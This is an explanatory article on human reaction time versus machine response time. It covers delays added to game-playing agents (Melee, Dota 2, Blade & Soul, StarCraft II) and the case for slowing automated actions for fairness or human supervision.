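# Machine reaction speed and human reaction time in games and combat, and the case for slowing automated responses

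## Human reaction time and machine response time

Reaction time is the time from an event to the start of a person's response to it. For the simplest response, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, it is about a quarter of a second. Response time is the time from an event to a machine's action. A program that plays video games or trades shares can act within milliseconds, before a person has registered the event. This difference matters in contests, where the faster side may win on speed alone, and wherever a person has the job of stopping a machine that goes wrong. Game researchers and writers on automated weapons have proposed slowing machines on purpose. Whether that is sensible depends partly on the size of the difference, which varies with the task and the machine. People need longer to choose than to react, and longer still to judge, while some machines are far slower than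 people.

### Reacting to a single signal

Psychologists call a reaction time simple when there is one signal and one response, both known in advance, so the person only has to detect the signal. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand, aged 18 to 65. A black-and-white bull's-eye flashed to the left or right of a cross at irregular intervals of 1 to 1.8 seconds, and each person pressed a mouse button as fast as possible, for 120 trials. The mean reaction time was 231 milliseconds (ms), rising with age from 218 ms in the youngest group to 239 ms in the oldest. Each person's times also varied from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of about 40 ms.

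The 231 ms includes 11 ms for the monitor to show the picture and about 7 ms for the mouse to report the press, which leaves 213 ms for the person. Other large studies have reported means from 233 ms to nearly 400 ms, and Woods and colleagues suspect that much of this spread comes from slower equipment, which can add up to 100 ms. The usual figure of 250 ms is best read as a round number for a person at an ordinary computer. The healthy control group in *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances* had a median reaction time of 250 ms to a visual signal and 209 ms to a sound. People react faster to sound because it reaches the brain's central processing in around 10 ms, while a visual signal takes 20 to 40 ms.

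Woods and colleagues used a rapid tapping test to estimate how long each person took to start a finger movement, then subtracted that from the reaction time. This left about 131 ms for detecting the flash. Similarly, in *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action*, recordings of electrical activity in the brain showed a response to a visual pattern after roughly 110 ms, and the key press came after about 265 ms. So a good part of the quarter-second passes before the person can begin to act on the signal, and practice at moving the finger will not shorten that part.

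### The false-start rule

The false-start rule in sprinting is based on a lower limit to human reaction time. Sensors in the starting blocks record when a sprinter pushes off, and a push less than 100 ms after the gun counts as a false start. The reasoning is that nobody can hear the gun, process the sound and push that quickly, so the sprinter must have guessed when it would fire.

Measured starts are consistent with this. In *Coordination Aspects of an Effective Sprint Start*, trained sprinters took 0.152 seconds on average and college students 0.169, and the shortest start in either group was 0.131. Laboratories make much the same assumption. Woods and colleagues counted any press within 110 ms of the flash as a false alarm, and *Differential Functional Changes in Visual Performance during Acute Exposure to Microgravity Analogue* describes visual reaction times under 100 ms as physiologically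 unreasonable and the product of anticipation or chance. This is somewhat circular, because a laboratory that discards every response below 110 ms cannot detect a genuine response at 95 ms.

The dispute about the rule is largely over what the sensors measure. A starting block registers a push only when the force passes some threshold, and force takes time to build up. *On the apparent decrease in Olympic sprinter reaction times* concluded that Olympic sprinters seemed to react faster than their predecessors because manufacturers had lowered their proprietary force thresholds, not because of training. The same start could then be legal on one set of blocks and lead to disqualification on another. The paper's supporting material argues for estimating the minimum reaction time statistically, as the mean minus three standard deviations, which would tie the limit to the athletes and equipment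 actually in use.

A single limit may also not suit both men and women. Female sprinters at the 2004 Athens Olympics had slower mean reaction times than men, and *On the Implications of a Sex Difference in the Reaction Times* used the published results of the 2008 Beijing Games to examine whether the fastest possible times differ too. If they do, a single limit gives women slightly more room to guess without penalty. However, the recorded times would also differ if women reacted as quickly as men but pushed more lightly, because a lighter push takes longer to reach the threshold. These doubts don't move the human minimum very far from a tenth of a second, and a machine with a response time of 10 ms is well below any version of the limit.

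### Choosing and judging

Choice reaction time is reaction time when the person must first decide which of several responses fits. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders showed in 1868 that it is longer than simple reaction time. In the early 1950s the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman found out how it grows. Hick placed a person in front of a ring of ten lamps, each paired with a Morse key under a different finger, lit a random lamp every five seconds and timed the key press. The result of this work, the Hick–Hyman law, is

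RT = a + bH

where RT is the mean reaction time, a is the time that does not depend on the choice (seeing and moving), b is the extra time for each bit of uncertainty, and H is the uncertainty in bits. For n equally likely options, H = log₂ n, the number of times one can halve the set of options before a single one is left. (Hick himself used n + 1, to allow for the uncertainty about whether any signal would come.)

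With illustrative values of a = 200 ms and b = 150 ms per bit, the law predicts a reaction time of 200 + 150 × 3 = 650 ms for eight equally likely options, where H is 3 bits. Each doubling of the number of options adds 150 ms, so the time is 350 ms for two options and 800 ms for sixteen.

When some options are more likely than others, H is the average of log₂(1/p) over the options, weighted by the probability p of each. If one of the eight signals comes half the time and the other seven share the remaining half equally, H falls to about 2.4 bits and the mean reaction time to about 560 ms, nearly a tenth of a second less than when all eight are equally likely. The slope b also depends on how naturally the response matches the signal, and for some responses, such as eye movements towards a target, extra options add little or no time.

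The law applies only when the person knows the list of possible signals, recognises each on sight and knows the right response to each. With the same illustrative values, even a thousand equally likely options would take only 1.7 seconds. A person who has to decide whether an unidentified aircraft is hostile has just two answers available, but may well need many seconds or some minutes. The extra time is spent finding out what the event is, by waiting for a second reading, comparing it with what ought to be there or asking someone. No formula for choice reaction time covers that, and quoting 250 ms as "human reaction time" in such a case understates the time needed by a factor of ten or more.

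### The parts of a machine's response time

A machine's response time is the sum of three parts:

response time = sensing + computing + acting

Sensing is the time from an event to its appearance in the data. A camera that takes sixty pictures a second may record an event up to 17 ms late. Computing is the time from data to decision, and acting is the time until the decision takes effect, which may include sending a command over a network or moving a control surface. In *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on programs that learn by trial and error, Liotet (2023) argues that such delays occur in practically every sequential problem, including those that look free of them.

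A small neural network trained to control a vehicle or a game character turns an observation into an action in one pass through a fixed number of calculations, which takes milliseconds on ordinary hardware. Programs that search or reason before they act can take much longer. Liotet recalls that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, took more than 30 seconds over its first move. This delay didn't matter because the position in Go doesn't change while a player thinks.

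In a game that does not wait for the player, the delay before an answer takes effect also matters. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish response latency, the time between a program observing the game and returning an answer, from what they call action age, which runs from the same observation until the game applies the answer. Action age is longer whenever the answer has to wait for the game's next step. In one example from *Snake*, in which the player steers a lengthening snake around a board, the snake moved every 667 ms and the program took 824 ms to answer. The program chose to turn left, which was safe on the board it had observed, but by the time the turn took effect the snake had moved down, and it ran into an obstacle.

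Isolating a model's computing time is as hard as measuring a person's reaction time through a mouse and a monitor. *OmniGameArena* (2026), a test of game-playing programs, pauses the game while the model computes, then runs it for the measured delay before executing the model's action. This requires a reliable measure of computing time, so the test excludes models whose timings also include queueing, network transfer and retries.

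### Language models in games that keep running

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can be capable but slow, because many of them write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Most tests pause the environment while the model reasons. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three games that keep running: *Freeway* (crossing lanes of traffic), *Snake*, and *Overcooked* (cooking alongside a scripted partner). Each game advances at a fixed rate, and if the model has not produced an action in time, the game applies a default one, such as carrying straight on. They measured time in tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes, so that hardware speed would not affect the results. The game took a step after every 32,000 tokens in the easiest condition and after every 4,000 in the hardest.

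In tests by Wen and colleagues, an agent that reasoned at length scored 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the loosest time limit and 0.05 under the tightest. An agent with a small reasoning budget responded in time, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. The researchers then ran a slow model and a fast one at the same time, letting the fast one read the slow one's unfinished reasoning. This pair still scored 0.58 under the tightest time limit and 0.50 in the hardest games.

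In *Orak* (2025), a collection of twelve video games, three language models took between 19.6 and 99.2 seconds per step in the strategy game *StarCraft*. At the easy level, all three had perfect scores with the game paused, but only GPT-4o, at 27.2 seconds per step, kept its perfect score in real time, even though GPT-4o-mini was faster. At the hard level, all three scored zero once the game ran in real time.

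A low score in a live game can mean that the model is too slow or that it cannot play. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) separates these causes by running the same 100 small visual games at different speeds. In one game, the player enters a code by clicking keys that drift about the screen. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, set to reason at length, passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 17% when they were slowed by a factor of four, 48% at a factor of sixteen, 57% at sixty-four, and 75% when they were frozen while it reasoned. Since only the speed changed, most of its failures at normal speed were failures to act in time. The gap between 57% and 75% suggests that some games stay hard for it as long as anything moves. This explanation does not hold for weaker models. GPT-6 Luna, averaged over easier and harder versions of the games, passed only about 30% even when they were frozen.

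For comparison, one of the two authors, who had not seen the games before, played 20 of them live and passed nine, taking 2.2 minutes on average to Astra's 7.2. This is a rough estimate from one player and 20 games, and someone who studies such games for a living is not a typical player. Still, it shows that a person could be faster than a machine in late 2026.

Pan and colleagues found that which of two models scores higher can depend on whether the game pauses while they respond. Their test has 180 tasks in six types of game and scores progress from 0 to 100. They compared GPT-6.1-sol, which reasons for about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a smaller kind of model that only scores a given list of choices and takes about half a second. With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types. With the games running, it averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51. Speed alone was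 not enough for a high score. The fastest model in the comparison responded in a quarter of a second and scored 7.42, while the best took 0.82 seconds and scored only 16.62. All the models received the state of the game as text, so the test leaves out the time and errors involved in reading a screen.

Part of the weakness comes from training. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained copies of one small language model on *Snake* and *Frogger*, another game about crossing a road. The copy trained on games that wait for each move lost at least 97% of its reward when time was short. A copy trained under a running clock, with time pressure rising gradually and new observations arriving while it reasoned, lost 18% on the kinds of task it had trained on and 31% on a kind it had not.

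A slow model can also produce fast actions without becoming faster itself. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for Jev, which raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19. Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write and run code, which raised its pass rate in live games from 9% to 31%. For the drifting keys, Astra wrote a script that found each key by image matching and clicked it within 200 ms, faster than the average person presses a button in response to a flash of light. A model's thinking time is therefore a poor guide to how fast the whole system can act.

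### Speed against accuracy

People and machines can both respond faster by accepting more errors. A person who responds on less evidence saves time but is wrong more often, and sometimes responds to nothing. A sprinter who guesses when the gun will fire makes the same tradeoff with more at stake. Even in the simple button test, Woods and colleagues found that participants with more false alarms had shorter reaction times, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). The link probably arose because a few lucky guesses fell inside the permitted window and counted as very fast hits.

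Experimenters can measure the trade-off between speed and quality in machines because they can set a machine's speed. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Win Fast or Lose Slow* by storing some of a language model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 8, which makes the model faster but cruder. They had these versions play against the original 16-bit version of the same model in the fighting game *Street Fighter*.

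| Share of layers stored in 4 bits | Response time (ms) | Matches won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 222 | 72.5 |
| 0.2 | 207 | 77.5 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 80.0 |
| 0.4 | 192 | 62.5 |
| 0.6 | 178 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 153 | 0.0 |

Kang and colleagues played 40 matches per pairing, so the difference between 77.5% and 80% is a single match and the exact position of the peak means little. The collapse below the peak is clear. This is partly because the game accepts only about five actions a second, so once the model answers within 200 ms, making it faster lowers the quality of its answers without any benefit.

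The best speed was different in their second test, simulated share trading. A larger model earned 17.2% in a day at 1,302 ms per decision, 26.5% at 713 ms and nothing at 558 ms. A smaller model lost money at every speed listed, and lost more at 386 ms (7.3%) than at 619 ms (3.3%), since responding faster did not make up for poor decisions. These figures are a poor guide to real profits, because they come from two shares on one day in a simulation whose rules give the faster trader the better price, but they do show that the best speed depends on the task.

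Reasoning effort works the same way. When Aggarwal and Welleck raised Astra's effort from low to very high, its pass rate rose from 58% to 75% with the games paused while it reasoned. At normal speed, the rate rose only from 8% to 9% because the extra reasoning came too late to use.

### Four reasons to slow a machine

Proposals to slow a machine have four different purposes, and the right delay for one can be useless for another.

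Games researchers usually slow a program to make its comparison with human players valid. Many video games show sixty images a second, so a program that acts on every image can act about fifteen times before a person first responds at 250 ms. Liotet repeats an argument from earlier work that leaving human delay out of the program gives it an unfair advantage. Unless the program's speed is near the human figure, the comparison can't show whether it plays more cleverly. With the slow language models described above, the experimenter slows the game instead.

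A company that sells a game wants an enjoyable opponent, so it does not need to match human reaction time and may prefer a program slower than any person if players like it better. Training, by contrast, requires realism. A pilot practising against a simulated enemy should face the delays expected of a real one, because habits learned against an opponent that reacts too quickly or too slowly may be wrong in combat.

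The fourth purpose of a delay is to let a human supervisor step in before an action takes effect. Pan and colleagues briefly note that a fast program can repeat a mistaken instruction many times before anyone intervenes. A delay of 250 ms would work well for a fair game but is too short for supervision. The supervisor has to notice the action, decide whether it is wrong and then stop it, and most of that is judgement, which takes seconds at the least.

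## Adding a delay to a game-playing AI

The simplest way to slow a game-playing program to human speed is to delay each of its actions by a fixed time. The program then has to learn to play with the delay, and ordinary training methods work poorly for this. Much of the research on the problem uses *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a fighting game from 2001 in which two players try to knock each other off a stage. The game is fast enough to push its professional players to the limits of their reaction time.

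### A Melee agent that responded in 33 milliseconds

Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, used reinforcement learning to train a program, called an agent, to play the game. The agent tried actions and received points for knocking out its opponent and fewer for doing damage. It read positions and speeds directly from the game's memory and chose among 54 combinations of stick position and button. After it had practiced for two weeks against older copies of itself, the researchers took it to two tournaments. It played ten ranked professionals, one of them ranked 16th, and knocked out each of them more often than they knocked it out, 65 times to 36 in total.

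The main criticism of the agent was its speed. Melee shows 60 frames (single images) a second, and the agent acted on every second frame, so it responded in 33 ms, while a person takes more than 200 ms. In its defence, Firoiu and colleagues pointed out that it played Captain Falcon, whose attacks take around 15 frames (250 ms) to become dangerous, so quick responses help him less than most characters. When they added a delay of two or four frames, agents still played fairly well, but performance fell sharply at around six to ten frames (100 to 167 ms), which is still shorter than a person's reaction time.

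### The action queue

A year later, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, tried to reach a human delay by placing a queue between the agent and the game. The agent works in steps, each of which may cover several frames, and the same three things happen at every step:

1. The agent observes the current state of the game and the actions waiting in the queue.
2. It chooses a new action, which joins the back of the queue.
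3. The action at the front leaves the queue, and the game executes it.

If the queue holds d actions, each action takes effect d steps after the agent chooses it. If d is 3, the queue at step 10 holds the actions chosen at steps 7, 8 and 9. The agent adds a new action, which will take effect at step 13, and the game executes the one from step 7. The agent still acts at every step, so the queue delays its actions without reducing their number.

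To compare the delay with human reaction time, one has to convert steps into frames:

response time = d × f + (f − 1)/2

where f is the number of frames in a step. The first term is the wait in the queue. The second is there because an event can happen partway through a step, and the agent does not observe it until the next step begins. With d = 7 and f = 2, the response time is 14.5 frames, or about 242 ms. With d = 6 it is 12.5 frames, or 208 ms. Firoiu and colleagues took 12 frames (200 ms) as the shortest plausible human reaction time, so both settings qualify. These figures could be one frame (17 ms) too low, since the formula gives an agent with no queue and no skipped frames a response time of zero, and the researchers themselves count it as one frame.

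### Why a delay makes learning hard

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next state of the game depends only on the current state and the action the agent chooses now. With a queue, the next state depends on an action from d steps ago instead. The assumption holds again if the waiting actions count as part of the state, but this makes the number of states much larger. If the agent has |A| actions to choose from, there are |A| ways to fill each of the d places in the queue, so

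number of states with delay = |S| × |A|^d

where |S| is the number of states in the game itself. With 30 actions and d = 7, every state of the game comes in 30⁷, or about 22 billion, versions. With the 54 actions of the 2017 Melee agent, the figure is about 1.3 trillion, and each further step of delay multiplies it by 54 again.

No agent could visit all these states, but a neural network doesn't have to, because what it learns about one queue carries over to similar ones. It still has to predict how the queued actions will change the game before its new action takes effect, and in Melee small differences matter a great deal. Each character is in one of more than three hundred animation states, such as jumping, rolling or being stunned, and the best action depends on which one it is. An attack that would hit can miss if the opponent is slightly farther away. An agent may choose an attack while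 its character is free to move, but the character may be stunned by the time the attack leaves the queue.

A delay also makes it harder to tell which action earned a reward. Firoiu suspected in 2017 that this was the main reason his agents failed with delays of six to ten frames. The training method for the 2018 agents partly addressed this problem. With a delay of d steps, an action chosen at step t can't affect anything before step t + d, so the method ignored all earlier rewards when evaluating that action.

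Firoiu and colleagues tested how delay affects agents trained with a standard learning method. They trained agents on six Atari games for 200 million frames, with delays from zero to 333 ms. Scores fell as the delay grew in five of the games, and the results were mixed in *Ms. Pac-Man*. In Melee, they trained agents for a day against the game's built-in opponent, with delays of up to five 50 ms steps. Longer delays led to slower learning and lower final scores. All these agents could observe the queue of waiting actions, which gave them the information they needed to work out what those actions would do, but they failed to learn to use it.

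Liotet proved that a longer delay lowers the highest total reward an agent can attain, even with perfect training. An action already in the queue can't respond to a surprise. In a fair contest, the delay is meant to impose this loss, because human players suffer it too. But people have also practised acting with a delay all their lives. If an agent is given a human delay and hasn't learned to cope with it, the result of a match will underestimate its skill.

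### Predicting where the action will land

Liotet sorts the remedies for delay into three groups. An agent can treat the queue as part of the state, as described above. It can ignore the queue and act on the last state it observed, which is crude but sometimes works well. Or it can use a model of the game to predict the state in which its action will take effect.

Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum chose prediction. They trained a network P that takes a state and an action and estimates the next state. Before each decision, the agent starts from the state it observes and runs P once for each action in the queue, beginning at the front:

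prediction k = P(prediction k − 1, queued action k)

Here k goes from 1 to d, prediction 0 is the observed state, and prediction k is the estimated state k steps ahead. After d predictions, the agent has an estimate of the state in which its new action will take effect. In the example with d = 3, it starts from state 10, applies actions 7, 8 and 9 in turn to estimate state 13, and chooses action 10 to suit that estimate. This is much like choosing without a delay, except that the state is estimated rather than observed.

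The idea came from research on human perception, which suggests that the brain constantly anticipates the near future. In the flash-lag illusion, people see a moving object ahead of where it is. This anticipation helps explain how someone with a slow motor system can return a tennis serve.

The network P combines three smaller networks:

P(s, a) = F × (s + D) + (1 − F) × N

D estimates how much each part of the state will change, N produces a new value from scratch, and F is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much each contributes. D suits a character's position, which changes gradually. N can help when something changes abruptly, such as when a running character is stunned. The researchers trained P by comparing its predictions with the states that actually followed. An obvious weakness of P is that the queue contains only the agent's own actions. P therefore has to treat the opponent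 as part of the environment and predict their actions from how such situations usually develop.

Firoiu and colleagues then compared three agents with the same delay, four steps of three frames each (about 217 ms). One predicted all four steps, one predicted two, and one predicted none. Against the built-in opponent, prediction made the results slightly worse, because this opponent is easy to exploit without it and the extra computing slows training. When the three agents trained against each other, the one that predicted all four steps beat the other two by a wide margin.

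### Matches against a professional

The human opponent was Professor Pro, then the best player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world. The first player to score four knockouts won each game.

| Delay (steps of two frames) | Response time (ms) | Steps predicted | Days of training | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 208 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 208 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 242 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

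At the same delay, the agent with prediction won three games out of eight after three days of training, while the agent without it lost all six after a week. This fits the idea that prediction helps, but there were very few games. If the two agents were equally good and the three wins fell at random among the 14 games, the predicting agent would get all three about 15% of the time. The contest between agents is better evidence for prediction than the matches with Professor Pro.

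It is also hard to say how much the delay weakened the agents' play. The 2017 agent, with a response time of 33 ms, outscored players ranked 16th and 31st. The 2018 agents, with a response time of more than 200 ms, lost to Professor Pro, who was ranked 41st. These results would be expected if speed explained much of the earlier success, but the agents also differed in their training, and no undelayed version of the 2018 agents played Professor Pro.

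Prediction also limited how long the delay could be. The agent had to run its prediction model, P, once per step of delay before every decision, and with nine steps (about 308 ms) it could not keep up with a live game. Firoiu and colleagues suggested computing some of the predictions in advance.

### How OpenAI Five came to respond in about 200 ms

*Dota 2* is a slower game than Melee, with two teams of five players who each control one character, or hero. The AI company OpenAI built OpenAI Five, a program that plays all five heroes on a team. When the company announced it in June 2018, the program's average response time was 80 ms, which the company acknowledged was faster than a human's (OpenAI, 2018). In The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018), Greg Brockman of OpenAI explained the figure. Dota runs at 30 frames a second, and the program observed every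 fourth frame, so an event was 1.5 frames old on average when the program observed it. The program could act on the next frame, so the average delay was 2.5 frames of 33 ms each, or 82.5 ms.

In July, before a public match against strong human players, OpenAI raised its program's response time to 200 ms. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence that this changed how the program played, and attributed the program's strength more to teamwork and coordination than to reflexes. This is plausible for a team game. OpenAI had said in June that differences in speed matter most in one-on-one games, where one of its earlier programs had responded in 67 ms. But "no evidence of a change" is the developers' own observation, and the announcement includes no match between a fast version and a slow one. OpenAI also removed several restrictions on the game and enlarged the choice of heroes at the same time, so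 later results can't show the effect of speed alone.

OpenAI (2018) reported that in August 2018 the slowed program won a best-of-three match against players in the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally. It lost an extra game in which the audience chose its heroes. Later that month it lost both its games at The International, the main Dota tournament. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, in two games, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. The final version still took around 200 ms to respond, so the improvement must have come from something other than speed, most likely the further training.

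*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) explains how the final response time arose. The program observed the game in bundles of four frames. The game ran for another four frames while the program computed its action, which then took effect. The response came five frames after an event in the last frame of a bundle, or eight frames after an event in the first, because the program had to wait for the other three frames. At 30 frames a second, this is 167 to 267 ms, with an average of about 217 ms.

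Only part of the delay was for fairness. Berner and colleagues said they used every fourth frame both to make the games run faster and to bring the program closer to human speed. They let the game continue during the computation to save computing power, since neither the game nor the network then had to wait for the other, but this lengthened the program's response time. They compared that response time with the usual human figure of 250 ms and added that people are probably slower during a real game of Dota.

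OpenAI Five had a delay of one four-frame step, so its action queue held only one action and the number of states grew by a factor of |A| just once. The Melee agents needed six or seven steps to reach a similar delay in milliseconds. Longer steps would have made learning easier for them too, but would have prevented short jumps with some characters, which require releasing the button within two frames of pressing it. How hard it is to learn with a 200 ms delay therefore depends partly on how precisely players must time their actions in a game.

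### A delayed agent in *Blade & Soul*

In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Oh, Rho and colleagues at the South Korean games company NCSOFT describe agents they built for one-on-one duels in *Blade & Soul*, an online game with its own world championship. They delayed each agent's decisions by 230 ms on average to match the average reaction time of professionals in that game. The human and the agent also played the same type of character with the same skills.

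The three agents had different styles because they were scored differently in training. The aggressive agent lost points for every moment a duel lasted and for keeping its distance. The defensive agent had neither penalty, and its scoring gave more weight to its own health than to its opponent's. The balanced agent's scoring was in between. Two former world champions tested all three, and the agents then played three other professionals at the 2018 world championship.

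| Agent's wins and losses against | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 5–1 | 2–1 | 1–2 |
| Second tester | 4–0 | 2–4 | 4–1 |
| Professionals at the championship | 2–0 | 1–2 | 0–2 |
| Total | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

The three agents together won 62% of their games, but the aggressive one accounts for all of that lead. The other two won 10 games and lost 12. Since all three had the same delay, response time can't explain the difference. Oh and colleagues learned from interviews after the first test that human players often need a short break between exchanges of blows, and the aggressive agent never gave them one.

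The agents' results against another program support this explanation. Each played 1,000 duels against an agent trained without any particular style. The aggressive agent had the lowest win rate, 59.5%, compared with 63.8% for the balanced agent and 63.2% for the defensive one, so its style was especially effective against people. The human results come from only 34 games, and the two testers could play as many games as they liked against each agent, so their exact percentages mean little.

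### What a delay changes in the play

In a fighting game, a delay determines which attacks a player can respond to. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a test environment based on a simple fighting game, defines this precisely. An attack's startup, the frames before it can hit, is the time an opponent has to see it begin and block it. Its recovery, the frames afterwards in which the attacker is still committed to it, is the time the opponent has to punish a miss. For a given delay, each of these responses is always, sometimes or never possible.

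Captain Falcon's attacks in Melee have a startup of around 15 frames, which is close to the limit of what a player with a 242 ms response time can react to. Many other characters have attacks that are ready in half that time, so a player with this delay can't block them by reacting and has to anticipate them. An agent with a 33 ms response time can react in many situations where a person has to guess, so a match between the two doesn't compare how well they guess.

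Training with a delay may also produce a more robust agent. *FootsiesGym* compares an agent trained with no delay and one trained with a delay of 12. The undelayed agent did better against an opponent that pressed buttons at random, but its play was brittle overall. The delayed agent won nearly every game against an opponent that did nothing. Both opponents are very weak, so these results are weak evidence of how either agent would do against a competent player.

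Making decisions more often does not always help an agent either. Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026), in *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, let agents in fighting games choose both an action and how long to hold it. In most cases, the agents did best when they consistently held their actions for a long time, which made them less responsive. This result concerns how often an agent decides, not the delay before its decisions take effect.

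Human reaction times also vary from trial to trial, while a queue of fixed length always adds the same delay. Firoiu and colleagues expected variable delays to be much harder to model. Researchers have since made progress with them in simpler games. *Rainbow Delay Compensation* (2025) tested agents on several games, including *Tag*. When observations in *Tag* arrived between 3 and 9 steps late, a basic agent scored 127 and the best agent designed to compensate for the delay scored 189.

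### Melee agents in 2026

Not every Melee agent built after 2018 had a human delay. *project nabla* (2022), which learned from recorded tournament games, had a delay of two frames. Its developer put human reaction time at around 18 frames and left a realistic delay for future work. Firoiu's later agent, described in *Slippi-AI* under the account name vladfi1, also starts by imitating recorded matches, which Firoiu says makes it play much more like a person than the 2017 agent did. Many Slippi-AI releases have delays of 18, 21 or 24 frames (300 to 400 ms). These are longer than the average person's simple reaction time, and at least as long as the delay at which the 2018 agent could no longer keep up with a live game.

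In *Faynt* (October 2026), Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues tested these releases against their own agent, also called Faynt, which has no added delay. Faynt has a small version with 10 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and a large one with 75 million. Both learned first from about 840,000 human matches and then through reinforcement learning. The table shows the games Faynt won when both sides played the same character, one the opponent had trained on.

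| Opponent | Opponent's delay | Won by small Faynt | Won by large Faynt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen Slippi-AI releases | 350 or 400 ms | 240 of 244 | 149 of 244 |
| – one release specialising in the character Fox | 350 ms | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| – a second Fox specialist | 400 ms | 12 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| A Slippi-AI version without delay | none | 68 of 68 | 58 of 68 |
| Seven agents from Firoiu's 2017 project | none | 238 of 238 | 234 of 238 |

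Janati and colleagues state that they have not isolated the effect of the delay, so the 240 wins out of 244 do not show how much difference 350 ms makes. Their other results suggest that the delay was not decisive. The small Faynt also won every game against opponents with no delay, so it was the better player even on equal terms. The large Faynt had the same speed advantage over the Fox specialists but lost 19 of 24 games to them, so a delayed agent can beat an undelayed one by playing better.

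The training history of the small Faynt supports this. It won 4 of 34 games against the first of the two Fox specialists in the table after its first round of reinforcement learning, and all 12 games after a second round with different settings. The delay on each side was the same both times, so the improvement came from the training. The 12 wins may slightly overstate Faynt's strength, because Janati and colleagues used matches against several Slippi-AI releases to choose which version to keep.

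All these games were between programs, so they don't show how well a Slippi-AI release with a delay of 350 ms would do against a leading professional, the comparison Firoiu began with Professor Pro. Faynt can't show this either, because Janati and colleagues wanted the strongest possible agent and so gave it no delay. On recorded games, the small Faynt took 5.2 ms on average to choose an action, well within a single frame, so in a live match against a person it would have the same speed advantage that critics objected to in 2017. Measuring how much a human delay weakens such an agent would require training it both with and without one, then having both versions play the same professionals.

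## Why equal reaction time does not make an equal contest

A program that waits 250 ms before each action responds about as fast as a person. It may still aim better, act more often and take in more of the game at once, so the delay alone doesn't make the contest equal. AlphaStar, a program that beat two professional players of the strategy game *StarCraft II* in December 2018, took 350 ms on average to respond to what it observed. That is longer than a typical human reaction time, but many players still complained that it had won on speed.

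### The argument for slowing a game-playing AI

The usual argument has three premises:

1. A contest between a person and a program should measure strategy, meaning how well each side decides what to do.
2. Speed wins games independently of strategy.
3. Delaying the program's actions removes what its speed contributes.

If all of this is true, a match against a delayed program shows which side has the better strategy. Oh and colleagues reasoned this way about their *Blade & Soul* agents. They called reaction time the most important factor when a person faces an AI in a fighting game, so they delayed the agents to remove the AI's advantage.

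Whether a contest should measure strategy depends on what one wants to learn. Korzekwa (2019) gives one reason to measure it in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for AI Impacts, a group that studies progress in AI. Everyone already knows that computers do things faster than people, so a win by speed teaches little about whether a program makes better decisions. Another reason, from Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, is that StarCraft's designers built the game around the limits of human reaction time and action rate, so a player without those limits is in effect playing a different game.

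The premises about speed and delay are claims about how games work, so evidence can count against them. The AlphaStar matches are evidence against the claim that a delay removes the contribution of speed.

### AlphaStar's matches against two professionals

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. A game takes around ten minutes. Players choose one of three races, each with its own units and buildings. They see only the parts of the map near their own forces. Players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling individual units in battle "micro". Good micro often lets the smaller army win, so players benefit from giving more useful orders in a few seconds. This rate is usually measured in actions per minute (APM).

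Google's AI company DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human play, then had hundreds of versions of it play each other. On 12 December 2018, AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, five games to none, although TLO was not playing his usual race. A week later it beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score. MaNa was one of the ten strongest players of Protoss, the race both sides used.

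DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), reported that the program averaged 277 actions per minute, while its opponents MaNa and TLO averaged 390 and 678. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better macro and micro decisions, not through faster clicking or reactions. Five days later, the company clarified that TLO's keyboard settings had inflated his figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

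### How an average can hide a burst

Korzekwa went through the replay files, which list every order each player gave. The table shows his figures for the second game against MaNa.

| | AlphaStar (APM) | MaNa (APM) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the game | 180 | 270 |
| Fastest five seconds | 495 | 615 |

MaNa appears faster on both measures, but he reached his peak early in the game, when little was happening. He was switching his selection back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders, and may have been warming up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game. Within a few seconds, it moved its units around MaNa's army, concentrated fire on the most vulnerable targets and lifted enemy units off the ground to disable them.

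Such a burst is too short to show up in the average. Five seconds at 500 APM is about 42 actions, which add about 4 APM to the average over a ten-minute game.

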